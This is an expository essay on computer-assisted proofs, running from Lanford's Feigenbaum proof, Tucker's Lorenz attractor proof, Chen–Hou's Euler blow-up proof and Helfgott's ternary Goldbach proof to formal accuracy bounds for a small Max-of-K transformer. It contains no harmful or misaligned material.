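An early proof of this kind concerns the rule that replaces x by 1 − μx². When μ is small, the results of applying the rule repeatedly settle on one number. As μ increases, they alternate between two numbers, then cycle through four, then eight. The doublings continue until μ reaches about 1.401155, and the gaps between them shrink by a factor approaching 4.669. Mitchell Feigenbaum found the same factor for many other rules. He based his explanation on conjectures about an operator T, which turns one function into another.

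Let ψ be a function on the interval from −1 to 1 with a single peak, of height 1, at 0. The operator applies ψ twice, keeps only a small interval around 0, and magnifies it to the original size:

Tψ(x) = −(1/a) ψ(ψ(−ax)), where a = −ψ(1).

If ψ has a cycle of length 8 that passes through the small interval, Tψ has a cycle of length 4. Feigenbaum conjectured that some function g is a fixed point of T. Near g, T should stretch differences in exactly one direction, by a factor of about 4.669, and eventually shrink them in all others.

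In *A Computer-Assisted Proof of the Feigenbaum Conjectures*, Lanford (1982) announced a proof of essentially all of this. He started from an explicit polynomial ψ₀ of degree 20, which begins 1 − 1.5276x² + 0.1048x⁴. He considered all functions within 0.01 of ψ₀, measuring distance by adding up the differences between the coefficients of a suitable series.

T stretches in one direction, so it does not satisfy the contraction theorem. Lanford therefore chose one coordinate, u, roughly along that direction and grouped all the others as v. His modified Newton map, which has the same fixed points as T, divides the step in u by 3.669 (4.669 − 1) and moves v as T does.

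The slope of T at a function is an infinite matrix, because a function has infinitely many coefficients. Lanford proved these bounds on its four blocks, valid throughout the region:

| Effect of a small change | Bound for T |
|---|---|
| u on u | between 4.521 and 4.817 |
| u on v | at most 0.756 |
| v on u | at most 0.560 |
| v on v | at most 0.719 |

We can now bound the slope of the modified map. A change of size 1 in u produces a change of at most 0.148/3.669 ≈ 0.040 in u and 0.756 in v, or about 0.80 in total. A change of size 1 in v produces at most 0.560/3.669 ≈ 0.153 in u and 0.719 in v, or about 0.87 in total. Lanford rounds the larger total up to 0.9. The computation also showed that the defect of ψ₀ under the modified map is below 4 × 10⁻⁶. An exact fixed point therefore lies within 4 × 10⁻⁶/(1 − 0.9) = 0.00004 of the polynomial, and the proof would have worked with a defect 250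 times as large.

The four bounds also prove the claim about stretching. Lanford needed (α − 1)(1 − δ) > βγ, where α is the effect of u on itself, δ is the effect of v on itself, and β and γ are the cross effects. In the worst case, the left side is 3.521 × 0.281, or about 0.99, and the right side is 0.560 × 0.756, or about 0.42.

A computer can't calculate infinitely many matrix entries, so Lanford bounded all but finitely many of them by analysis and used interval arithmetic for the rest. He estimated that someone with a non-programmable calculator could check a carefully chosen minimal set of estimates in a few days. Two years later, in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (1984), he still described strict estimates of continuous quantities as a less familiar use of computers than numerical exploration or testing whether an integer is prime.

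Once the theorem guarantees a fixed point, the same method certifies as many of its digits as needed. Using a longer polynomial with forty terms, Lanford bounded the error by 1.5 × 10⁻²³ for |x|² below 1.5. Later proofs needed less computation, including one by Lanford that shows only that the fixed point exists and leaves out the stretching. According to the encyclopedia article *Oscar Lanford*, Mikhail Lyubich published the first computer-free proof of both parts in 1999.

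### Tucker's proof: where the computation has to stop

The system that Edward Lorenz introduced in 1963 is a crude model of the atmosphere. Three quantities change at rates x′, y′ and z′:

- x′ = −10x + 10y
- y′ = 28x − y − xz
- z′ = −(8/3)z + xy

In simulations, almost every starting point moves towards the same butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, and then wanders around it without settling down. Nearby points separate by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time on average, so a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place grows to the size of the attractor within about 45 units. Because a long simulation diverges from the true path from its starting point, simulations alone could not prove that the attractor exists. Stephen Smale included the problem in his list for the twenty-first century, and Tucker (2002) solved it in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*.

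Tucker follows paths only a short distance at a time. He covers a region N in the plane z = 27 with small rectangles. His program carries each rectangle along the flow to a nearby plane, bounds the error, and replaces the result with a rectangle guaranteed to enclose it. If the new rectangle is too large, the program cuts it into pieces and follows each one. It repeats this until the pieces return to z = 27 from above.

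If all of them land inside N, every point of N that returns must return to N, and the same holds for every later trip. So a finite computation gives a conclusion about all future time. Errors do not build up from trip to trip, because each new trip starts in a rectangle that the program has already checked.

This shows that paths stay near some attracting set. To show that the set is chaotic, Tucker had to prove that nearby points separate, which required a lower bound on amplification. He gave each rectangle a cone (a range of directions) and proved that the flow carries every cone into the cone at the place where it lands. He then bounded from below how much the flow stretches lengths within the cones.

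Some trips shrink lengths in every direction, so Tucker had to combine the stretching over several trips. N also contains a line whose points flow to the origin and never return, and a short segment that crosses this line gets cut in two. Tucker proved that a segment cut this way more than doubles in length before it meets the line again. If we always keep the longer piece, the segments keep growing until one spreads over the whole attractor.

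The same line is where the computation breaks down. The origin is a fixed point of the flow, so nothing moves there, and paths close to it move very slowly. In suitable coordinates, the flow near the origin is approximately

x₁′ = 11.8x₁, x₂′ = −22.8x₂, x₃′ = −2.67x₃.

A path leaves the neighbourhood only as x₁ grows. If it enters with x₁ = δ, x₁ takes a time of about ln(0.1/δ)/11.8 to reach 0.1. Making δ ten times smaller adds about 0.2 to this time. A rectangle that straddles the line contains points with δ as small as we like, so neither the passage time nor the stretching has an upper limit. Because the passage time is unbounded, no fixed number of steps can carry the whole rectangle past the origin.

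If the flow near the origin were exactly linear, a formula would give each path's exit point. For example, a path that enters a cube of half-width 1 through the top leaves through a side at height |x₁|^0.226, where x₁ is measured on entry. The formula requires no step-by-step integration, so the passage time doesn't matter.

The true equations also contain products such as x₁x₃. Tucker used a normal form, a change of coordinates that removes nearly all the effect of these products. The change moves points at distance up to r by at most r²/2. In the new coordinates, the flow is linear apart from a remainder G, whose size is at most

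7 × 10⁻⁹ · r²⁰/(1 − 3r).

Tucker applies this in a cube of half-width 0.1, where the bound is 10⁻²⁸. This bound would not be enough by itself, because an error that acts for an unlimited time can grow to any size. But G also shrinks at least as fast as the tenth power of x₁, and at least as fast as the tenth power of the distance from the x₁ axis. The slowest paths have a tiny x₁ on the way in and stay close to the x₁ axis on the way out, so G nearly vanishes along them.

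The program therefore stops when a rectangle gets close to the origin, uses the formula to find where it comes out, and resumes from there. Tucker widens the rectangle by 0.005 on entry and by about 0.0056 on exit to allow for the changes of coordinates. These changes also reduce the precision of the cones by 20% and then by about 27%. He could accept this loss because the cones are already very narrow when they enter the cube.

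Proving the bound on G also required a computer. The coordinate change is an infinite series, and finding each coefficient involves dividing by a combination of the three rates above. The smallest divisor is about 0.0112, and dividing by it multiplies a term by about 89. Assuming this worst case for every early term gave very poor bounds, so Tucker had the program calculate the first 186,576 coefficients and covered all later ones by induction. As before, the proof explains one part, here with the linear formula, and bounds the remainder, G. But here theory covers what the computation leaves over, which is the reverse of the Kepler proof.

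According to Immler (2015), Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his programs. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Immler (2018) later certified the computations with an algorithm he had formally verified in a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a formal logic.

### Chen and Hou's proof: a blow-up that becomes a steady state

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity. For a long time, mathematicians asked whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that some quantity, such as the rate of spin, becomes infinite in finite time. A computer cannot represent an infinite value, so direct simulation cannot settle the question.

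The remedy is to divide out the growth. *Singularity Formation* (2026) gives the example u′ = u², which has the solution u = 1/(T − t) and becomes infinite at time T. But the product (T − t)u is always 1, so the blow-up is a steady state in rescaled variables. For a fluid, one also rescales space, and the steady state is a function, called the profile, rather than a single number.

Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou used this approach to prove blow-up for axially symmetric flows of the Euler equations in a domain with a boundary. *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations* (2022) contains the analysis, and its second part (2023) contains the rigorous numerics. Chen and Hou found an approximate profile by solving the rescaled equations forward in time until the solution had almost stopped changing.

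They did not need to find an exact profile. It was enough to show that a solution which starts near the approximate one stays near it for all rescaled time, because the original flow then blows up. Let m be the size of the difference between the solution and the approximate profile. In simplified form, m grows at a rate of at most

−λm + Cm² + ε,

where ε is the defect and λ measures how strongly the flow damps small differences. The Cm² term comes from the interaction of the difference with itself.

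Suppose that λ = 0.1, C = 10 and ε = 0.0001. At m = 0.005 the rate is at most −0.0005 + 0.00025 + 0.0001, which is negative, so a difference that starts below 0.005 can never reach it. If λ were zero, the bound on the rate would be positive for every m, and the argument would fail however small ε was. The method needs ε to be less than λ²/(4C), so damping ten times weaker requires a defect a hundred times smaller.

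Proving the damping was most of the difficulty. To first order, a linear operator L determines how a small difference changes, and some parts of L do not damp anything, such as the part that makes the velocity at one point depend on the spin of the fluid everywhere else. Chen and Hou split L into a leading part and a remainder. They designed the leading part so that they could prove it damps differences. The remainder has finite rank, meaning its output is always a combination of a fixed, finite set of functions.

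A system with two variables shows why the split helps:

x′ = −x + 5y, y′ = −y.

The −x and −y terms damp both variables at rate 1. The remaining term, 5y, has rank one. If we know only that this term can be five times as large as the difference, we have to allow for growth at a rate of 4. But if the system starts from x = 0 and y = 1, then at time s, y equals e⁻ˢ and x equals 5s·e⁻ˢ. x rises to about 1.84 and then decays to zero, so the system is stable.

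Chen and Hou similarly used a computer to approximate how the flow responds over space and time to each function in the finite set, and they rigorously bounded the errors. Because the equation is linear to first order, these responses can be combined to cover any output of the finite-rank part. The method works only because the set is finite, since a computer could not follow the infinitely many independent components of a general perturbation one at a time.

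They also had to choose how to measure the size of a difference. With the usual measures, which average squares, the strong flow perpendicular to the boundary introduces a large growth factor, so they used a weighted maximum and a weighted measure of roughness instead. In the small system above, the plain sum |x| + |y| can grow at first, but the weighted sum |x| + 100|y| shrinks at a rate of at least 0.95 from the start. The bounds in Lanford's proof also depend on the scale he chose for each coordinate.

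The first paper shows that blow-up follows if certain constants satisfy a list of inequalities, and the second uses interval arithmetic and error estimates to verify that they do. To reuse the method for another equation, a researcher has to find a new profile and verify the inequalities again.

### Profiles found with neural networks, and the position in 2026

Neural networks are now a common way to find approximate profiles. A physics-informed neural network takes a position as input and returns the value of the unknown function there. Training adjusts its weights to make the defect small. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) used such networks to find profiles that almost any small disturbance destroys. A proof for one of these has to handle the growing directions separately, as Lanford did with the single growing direction in his problem.

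Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, found an approximate profile for the Euler equations in unbounded space, without the boundary that Chen and Hou needed. They converted the network's output to splines, which are smoothly joined polynomials, and certified the profile in that form. The flow around the profile moves outwards, which suggests that it damps disturbances. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) reduces stability to a finite list of conditions, but until someone certifies them, there is no theorem that a blow-up lies near the approximate profile.

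In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, which add viscosity to the Euler equations. The theorem allows a smooth external force on the fluid, and *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that it does not resolve the problem without such a force.

In the same month, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Tao (2026) explains that their method adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow and lets the flow amplify them exponentially until they dominate it. The method then repeats the process at a finer scale. It depends on the corrections growing, whereas Chen and Hou had to keep errors from growing.

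The results for unforced fluids followed on 20 November. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a proof of unforced blow-up for the Euler equations by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, and one for the Navier–Stokes equations by Alpöge and Buckmaster. Both teams used AI heavily, and both results come with formal proofs in the proof checker Lean.

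The Navier–Stokes proof starts from a numerical solution that approximately repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then uses rigorous perturbation theory to obtain an exact solution. The formal proof assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported on 21 November that the profile and the interval arithmetic check were still unpublished. The Lean files therefore verify what follows from the profile, but evidence for the profile has to come from the separate computation.

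In all of these problems, a small remainder proves nothing without a bound on how much it can grow. The same is true when researchers replace one layer of a network with a readable imitation. If the two differ by at most 0.001 on every input, the effect of that defect on the final answer depends on how much the later layers can enlarge it. The contraction theorem needs a factor below 1 because it adds up infinitely many steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers. A proof can therefore tolerate growth in some layers, as long as the enlarged error stays smaller than the margin between the right answer and the next-highest-scoring one.

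## Proving that irregular terms cancel: the ternary Goldbach theorem

Most of the bounds so far come from adding up the sizes of the unexplained terms, which works when the terms are small. In the ternary Goldbach theorem, the sizes of the irregular terms add up to more than the main term, so a proof has to show that these terms largely cancel. That need for cancellation makes the theorem the closest mathematical case to bounding noise in a network.

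The theorem states that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes, as in 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. It goes back to letters between Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler in 1742. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all odd numbers above some constant C. Proofs of this kind estimate the number of ways to write N as a sum of three primes. The estimate is a main term plus a remainder, and the main term is often larger only when N is large. For example, N² exceeds 100N^1.5 only above N = 10,000. By 2002 the lowest known value of C was 2 × 10¹³⁴⁶, so no computer could check all the smaller numbers. *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (Helfgott, 2013) lowered C to 10²⁷, which is small enough for a computer to check the remaining numbers.

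### Counting with a circle

Let e(t) be the point on the unit circle in the complex plane that we reach from 1 after t full turns, so e(1/4) = i and e(1/2) = −1. For a number α between 0 and 1, define

S(α) = the sum of (log p) · e(αp) over all primes p up to N.

About one number in log n near n is prime, so the weights log p add up to roughly N.

S(α)³ is a sum over triples of primes, and the term for p, q and r contains the factor e(α(p + q + r)). Multiply by e(−Nα) and average over all α. If p + q + r = N, the term no longer depends on α and contributes its full weight. Otherwise it goes around the circle a whole number of times and averages to zero. Therefore

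∫₀¹ S(α)³ e(−Nα) dα = the total weight of all triples of primes that add up to N.

For N = 9, the triples are 3 + 3 + 3 and the three orderings of 2 + 2 + 5. The integral is (log 3)³ + 3(log 2)²(log 5), or about 3.65. For large N we cannot list the triples, but we only have to show that the integral is positive. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood developed this approach, called the circle method.

### The predictable part

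Near some values of α we can predict S. At α = 0 it is about N. At α = 1/2 every odd prime contributes in the direction −1, so S is about −N. At α = 1/3 a prime's direction depends on its remainder when divided by 3. About half of the primes leave remainder 1 and contribute in the direction e(1/3), and about half leave remainder 2 and contribute in the direction e(2/3). These two points average to −1/2, so S is about −N/2.

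This reasoning works on the major arcs, which are short intervals around fractions with small denominators. Helfgott uses even denominators up to 300,000 and odd ones up to 150,000. At N = 10²⁷ the major arcs cover less than 10⁻¹⁴ of the circle, but S is so large there that they supply the main term. The peak of S at 0 has height N and width about 1/N, so it contributes about N³ × 1/N = N² when S is cubed and integrated.

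Adding up all the peaks gives a main term between about 0.66N² and 1.15N² for odd N. For even N it is zero, as it should be, because three odd primes cannot have an even sum.

### Why adding absolute values fails

The minor arcs are the rest of the circle. S behaves irregularly there, and Helfgott had no precise formula for it, only upper bounds. The simplest way to use such a bound is

∫ |S|³ over the minor arcs ≤ (the largest |S| on the minor arcs) × ∫₀¹ |S|².

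In the last integral, averaging over α removes the terms for every pair of different primes and leaves the sum of (log p)², which is about N log N. Adding up the absolute values of the terms in S gives |S| ≤ N, so the minor arcs contribute at most N² log N. At N = 10²⁷, log N is about 62, and the main term may be as small as 0.66N². The bound is therefore up to 94 times too large, and this version of the argument works only if |S| stays below about N/94 on the minor arcs.

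If the terms of S pointed in random directions, |S| would typically be about √(N log N), or 2.5 × 10¹⁴. The target N/94 is about 10²⁵, so the theorem needs only a tiny part of the cancellation that random directions would give. But the proof has to establish that much cancellation for every α on the minor arcs.

The same approach fails for sums of two primes, because the peak at 0 contributes only N² × 1/N = N, while the integral of |S|² over the minor arcs is of order N log N. A better bound on |S| at individual points would not help, because this integral really is larger than the main term.

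### Rewriting the sum in two variables

Vinogradov's method starts from a formula that uses the divisors of n to pick out the primes. Let μ(d) be 1 if d is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number, and 0 if some prime divides d more than once. The sum of μ(d) log m over all ways to write n as a product dm is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For n = 6, the sum is log 6 − log 3 − log 2 + log 1 = 0.

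Substituting this formula turns S into a sum over two variables, d and m, whose terms contain e(αdm). The sum also includes powers of primes, but they add little. Helfgott uses a more flexible formula, Vaughan's identity, which has two adjustable cut-offs and produces two types of double sum.

In one type of sum, the variable m has only a smooth weight, such as log m. For a fixed d, each step in m turns e(αdm) by the same angle. Without the smooth weight, the sum over m is a geometric series, and its size is at most 1/|sin(παd)| however many terms it has. If each step is a tenth of a turn, that size never exceeds 3.24.

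In the other type, both variables have irregular coefficients:

T = the sum of aₘbₙ e(αmn) over m and n.

Here the proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. This gives

|T|² ≤ (the sum of |aₘ|²) × (the sum over m of |the sum over n of bₙ e(αmn)|²).

The coefficients aₘ now appear only through their sizes. Expanding the second factor gives terms for pairs n and n′, in which m occurs only in e(αm(n − n′)). The sum over m is again a geometric series.

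Suppose that m and n run from 1 to 1,000, all coefficients have size at most 1, and α is 1/1009. Adding absolute values gives |T| ≤ 1,000,000. We get a better bound by extending m to 1,009 in the second factor, which only adds squares and so cannot make the factor smaller. Over this range, the terms for two different numbers n and n′ cancel exactly, and each pair with n = n′ contributes at most 1,009. The second factor is therefore at most 1,000 × 1,009, and |T| is at most √(1,000 × 1,000 × 1,009), or about 31,800. This worst-case bound over all such coefficients is 31 times smaller than the bound from absolute values. The same argument shows that the matrix with entries e(αmn) has no singular value above √1009, or about 31.8.

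The size of the improvement depends on α. For α = 1/3, pairs that differ by a multiple of 3 do not cancel, and the bound improves by a factor of only about √3. In general, a fraction with denominator q improves the bound by a factor of about √q, as long as q is not too large compared with the ranges of m and n. This is why the method works on the minor arcs, which lie away from fractions with small denominators.

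### Recovering the lost logarithms

Helfgott (2015) explains in *The ternary Goldbach problem* that Vaughan's identity also increases the total size of the terms, from N in the original sum to about N(log N)². At N = 10²⁷ this weakens the bound by a factor of about 3,900, while a denominator of 300,000 improves it by a factor of only about 550. A careless use of the method would therefore give a worse bound than adding the absolute values of the original terms.

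*Minor arcs for Goldbach's problem* (Helfgott, 2012) shows how to reduce this loss. Much of the improvement comes from proving further cancellation between the positive and negative values of μ. The bound has no factor of log N in its main terms and falls roughly like (log q)/√q as the denominator q grows. At the edge of the major arcs, it is about N/49 when N = 10²⁷ and q is prime.

That is still short of the N/94 needed above. Helfgott makes up the difference in the other factor, the integral of |S|². He uses a large sieve, an inequality that limits the combined size of a sum at many well-separated values of α. Because S is a sum over primes, he can bound the contribution to this integral from arcs with denominators up to r by about 2N log r. For r = 300,000 that is about 25N, compared with 62N for the whole circle. As r increases, this bound grows slowly while the bound on |S| falls quickly,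 so the points where |S| could be largest account for only part of the integral. Helfgott also gives the primes smooth weights, chosen to make the main term larger relative to the remainder.

### The finite computations

The major arcs also need a proof, because the estimates there depend on how evenly the primes are distributed among the possible remainders. Dirichlet L-functions encode this distribution, and each modulus q has a finite family of them. Near a fraction with denominator q, S equals a predicted value plus an error with one term for each zero of these functions. A zero with real part β contributes a term that grows like N^β. At N = 10²⁷, this is about 3 × 10¹³ if β is 1/2, but if β is close to 1, the term could be nearly as large as the predicted value.

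The generalised Riemann hypothesis for these functions is that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. It was unproven when Helfgott wrote his proof, so he relied on a finite check by David Platt. For each modulus q that Helfgott needed, Platt proved that all such zeros up to a height (imaginary part) of at least 10⁸/q have real part 1/2. He used interval arithmetic, and the full computation took about 400,000 core-hours. For higher zeros, Helfgott allowed any real part from 0 to 1 and chose weights that made their contribution negligible. The proof in *Major arcs for Goldbach's problem* (Helfgott, 2013) therefore does not assume the hypothesis.

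The direct check of smaller odd numbers took much less work, because Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi had already shown that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. Helfgott and Platt built a ladder of primes with gaps of at most 4 × 10¹⁸. Every odd number in the ladder's range is the sum of a prime in the ladder and an even number that is itself a sum of two primes. The ladder reaches 8.875 × 10³⁰, beyond the 10²⁷ required. Building it up to 10²⁷ takes about 25 hours on one processor core and uses only whole-number arithmetic.

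Helfgott released the proof as a series of preprints in 2012 and 2013, summarised it in the proceedings of the 2014 International Congress of Mathematicians, and reworked it into a book manuscript in 2015.

### The 1997 proof and its assumption

Deshouillers, Effinger and colleagues had already proved the theorem in *A complete Vinogradov 3-primes theorem under the Riemann hypothesis* (1997), assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis limits S even where the two-variable method would otherwise be needed. They bound |S| by 0.18N/log N, which offsets the log N in the integral of |S|², and their analytic argument covers all odd numbers above 10²⁰.

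For smaller odd numbers, the hypothesis implies that subtracting some prime leaves an even number of at most 1.615 × 10¹². A computer search had shown that every even number from 4 to 10¹³ is a sum of two primes. The last part of that search, from 4 × 10¹¹ to 10¹³, took about 53 hours on a Cray supercomputer.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean library, written with Anthropic's Claude, that proves the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the library's version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Other versions cover wider families of functions, but the 1997 proof assumes only that all non-trivial zeros of all Dirichlet L-functions have real part 1/2, which the library proves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized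 Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his checks of the five theorems finished without errors.

The library therefore removes the assumption, so the 1997 argument now proves the ternary Goldbach theorem unconditionally. That argument still depends on its own analytic estimates and computer search, which the library does not contain. Helfgott's proof no longer needs Platt's computation, because the hypothesis covers zeros at every height.

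### Observed and proven cancellation

The corresponding theorem is fairly easy to prove for a random set of odd numbers as dense as the primes. After checking enough small cases, we could show that further exceptions are very unlikely. The primes resemble a random set in many ways, but they are one fixed set, so this argument doesn't prove the theorem for them.

A bound proved in general can be much weaker than the one observed in computed cases. Helfgott notes that the sum of μ(n)/n for n up to x has size at most √(2/x) for every x up to 10¹², which is about 0.0000014 at x = 10¹². The general bound available for his proof was 4/(5 log x), which is about 0.029 at the same point, some 20,000 times larger.

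Observations can also mislead. The function li(x), a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high at every value checked, up to 10¹⁹. But plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* notes that mathematicians have proved it becomes too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

Vinogradov and Helfgott proved cancellation from the known structure of the terms, using the product mn inside e(αmn) and a formula that expresses primes through divisors. Their proofs did not use the apparent randomness of the primes. Training supplies no comparable formula for a network's weights, but there are finitely many weights, and a computer can directly bound the largest singular value of a leftover weight matrix. This bound limits expressions built like T, with the matrix entries in place of e(αmn), for any coefficients. However, a network also applies non-linear steps such as softmax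 between its matrices, and a calculation that includes these steps no longer has this form.

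## Writing a proof for a trained network: the Max-of-K transformer

Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for a network that includes a softmax step. They wanted to know whether formal reasoning about a network can take less work than running it on every input. They chose a task small enough that they could also run the network on every input and compare each bound with the true accuracy.

### The task and the mechanism

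The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the right answer is the largest of them. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The network is a transformer with one attention layer, which has one head (one set of attention shares) and works with vectors of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights. They trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the trained networks are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

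The researchers studied one network in detail and then confirmed their findings on the others with summary measurements. The network makes its prediction at the last position, so only the attention paid from the last token matters. Multiplying out the weights turns the whole calculation into five tables:

- The attention table (64 × 64) gives the score that each possible last token assigns to each possible token.
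- The copying table (64 × 64) gives what each token would add to the 64 logits if it received all the attention.
- The direct table (64 × 64) gives what the last token adds to the logits along the direct path.
- Two small tables give the effect of a token's position on the scores and on the logits.

The attention table is very close to rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800, some 620 times the next largest, about 13. In the rank-one part, the attention score barely depends on the last token and rises by about 1.24 for each unit increase in the number being attended to. Each number therefore gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much attention as the number one below it.

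In the sequence 10, 20, 40, 38, the token 40 scores about 2.47 higher than 38, so it gets about 12 times as much attention. Their shares are about 92% and 8%, which leaves practically nothing for 10 and 20.

The copying table then determines how attending to a number changes the output logits. On average, the diagonal entry in a row is about 22 higher than the other entries, so attending to 40 mainly raises the logit for 40. This fails for numbers up to about 6, where some other entry in the row is larger than the diagonal one. The failure matters little because only (7/64)⁴ of all sequences, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. The entries of the direct table are only about 2.5 in size, and the position tables matter even less.

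One piece of evidence for this account is an ablation, a standard test in which researchers replace part of a network and measure the effect. When Gross and colleagues set the position scores to zero, the average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Other ablations use average values or values from another input. The proofs use pessimal ablations, which allow for the worst replacement rather than testing a single one.

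### Running every input

The longest proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. It doesn't replace any quantity with its worst-case value, and it doesn't explain how the network works. The general argument Q is trivial because the computation C returns the accuracy by definition.

For sequences of k tokens from an alphabet of v, with vectors of width d, the number of arithmetic operations in the check grows like v^(k+1)·k·d. The researchers estimate that this comes to about 2⁴⁷ here, and they chose k = 4 because it was the longest length for which the check was feasible.

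### The cubic proof

A shorter proof has to cover many sequences with one check. For each wrong answer w, the gap is the logit of w minus the logit of the true maximum. The network is right when the gap is negative for every w. Apart from the direct path and the small position effects, the gap is an average of each token's value from the copying table, weighted by softmax.

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the simplest bound assumes that all the attention goes to the most harmful token. That gives a certified accuracy of 0%, because a network that puts no attention on the largest number will get the answer wrong. A useful bound has to consider each token's effect together with the amount of attention that token attracts.

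Suppose the largest number appears twice, once in the last position, and two smaller tokens fill the other places. Before softmax scales the weights to add up to 1, let the two copies of the largest number have a combined weight of 1 and a value of −20. A token x has weight 0.3 and value 5, and a token y has weight 0.1 and value 30. The gap is then

- (−20 + 2 × 0.3 × 5)/1.6 = −10.6 with two copies of x,
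- (−20 + 2 × 0.1 × 30)/1.2 = −11.7 with two copies of y,
- (−20 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30)/1.4 = −11.1 with one of each.

The mixed sequence always lies between the other two. Replacing x with y changes the numerator and the denominator in a fixed proportion, so the ratio either rises throughout or falls throughout. If the gap is negative with two copies of x and with two copies of y, it is also negative for the mixture.

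Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains only the largest number, the last token and at most one other value. To cover [12, 50, 30, 20], for example, the program only has to check [12, 50, 12, 20] and [30, 50, 30, 20]. They call this property convexity, because the worst cases lie at the extremes and the program doesn't have to search between them.

The order of the tokens still matters slightly because the network gives some positions a little more attention than others, so the proof assumes the worst order. A general theorem shows that, with the last token fixed, the worst order puts the copies of the third value either in the positions that get the most attention or in those that get the least, and the program checks both. The program also adds the most harmful effect any single position could have on the logits, as if that position received all the attention. These assumptions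 may describe a sequence that cannot exist, but the true gap cannot be higher than the computed one.

The program then counts the sequences that the network certainly gets right. For example, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences with maximum 50, last token 20 and two other tokens below 50, because each of those two tokens has 50 possible values and the 50 can go in three places. If 45 of the values pass the pure check, the network certainly gets all 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences built from them right. The program counts the remaining 1,425 as wrong, although the network may well get most of them right.

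The program makes about 179,000 checks instead of 16.8 million. The number of operations grows like v³k², hence the name "cubic", and comes to about 2²⁵, or 34 million. The certified accuracy averages 0.9531. Using the same amount of computation to run the network on individual inputs would guarantee an accuracy only close to zero.

The proof uses only a small part of the account of the mechanism. It separates the paths and relies on the position effects being small, but it still requires looking up every entry in the attention and copying tables. It does not depend on attention rising with the size of the number.

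### Grouping small numbers and separating the paths

To run in less than cubic time, the program cannot check all 64³ (262,144) combinations of three tokens. It can no longer check the third value separately for each pair of maximum and last token.

The mechanism suggests which values to group. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied in detail, a smaller number that received as much attention as the maximum could typically add about 43 to a wrong answer's lead. Full attention to the maximum usually puts the right answer at least 7 ahead. The possible harm shrinks quickly with the distance between the two numbers:

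| Distance below the maximum | Typical worst harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 13 |
| 3 | about 1.1 |
| 4 | about 0.3 |

If the next-largest number is only one below the maximum, a harm of 13 could overturn the maximum's lead, so the smaller number's exact row in the copying table matters. If the gap is four, the proof can assume the worst row and lose very little.

The proof therefore chooses a minimum distance g for each combination of maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens. It groups all numbers at least g below the maximum. It then assumes that they have the most harmful copying values in the group and that they draw attention away from the maximum as strongly as any number in the group could, even though these two worst cases may come from different numbers. If the right answer still scores highest, the program counts every sequence that fits the description as right. It counts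 sequences that contain a smaller number less than g below the maximum as wrong. These make up about 6.9% of all sequences. The proof now needs about 6,300 checks.

The best distances are usually between 1 and 5. A naive search for them takes longer than running the network on every input, but the proof contains only the table of distances and the check that they work.

The proof also has to combine the paths in fewer steps. The copying table's contribution depends on the maximum, and the direct table's depends on the last token. Adding them for every pair and each of the 64 logits again takes 64³ steps. Instead, the program first finds the most harmful direct contribution to each logit over all last tokens, which takes 64² steps. It then adds that to the copying contribution for each maximum, which takes another 64². The result is valid, but it may use one last token for the direct path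 and another for attention.

### Adding bounds on quantities that share a variable

This kind of separation can waste a lot of precision, for the same reason that interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x. Suppose we want the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), and x, y and z can each be 1 or 2:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, x = 1 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| f, x = 2 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| g, z = 1 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
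| g, z = 2 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

f and g each have a minimum of −0.1, so minimising them separately gives a lower bound of −0.2 on their sum. But f reaches its minimum only at y = 1 and g only at y = 2. The true minimum of the sum is 9.8 for either value of y.

The mean-plus-difference trick recovers the lost precision. It takes the following steps:

1. Average f over x, which gives 0 for y = 1 and 10 for y = 2.
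2. Add this average to g and find the minimum. The sum is always within 0.1 of 10, so the minimum is 9.9.
3. Find the minimum of what is left of f after subtracting its average, which is −0.1.
4. Add the two minima, which gives 9.8.

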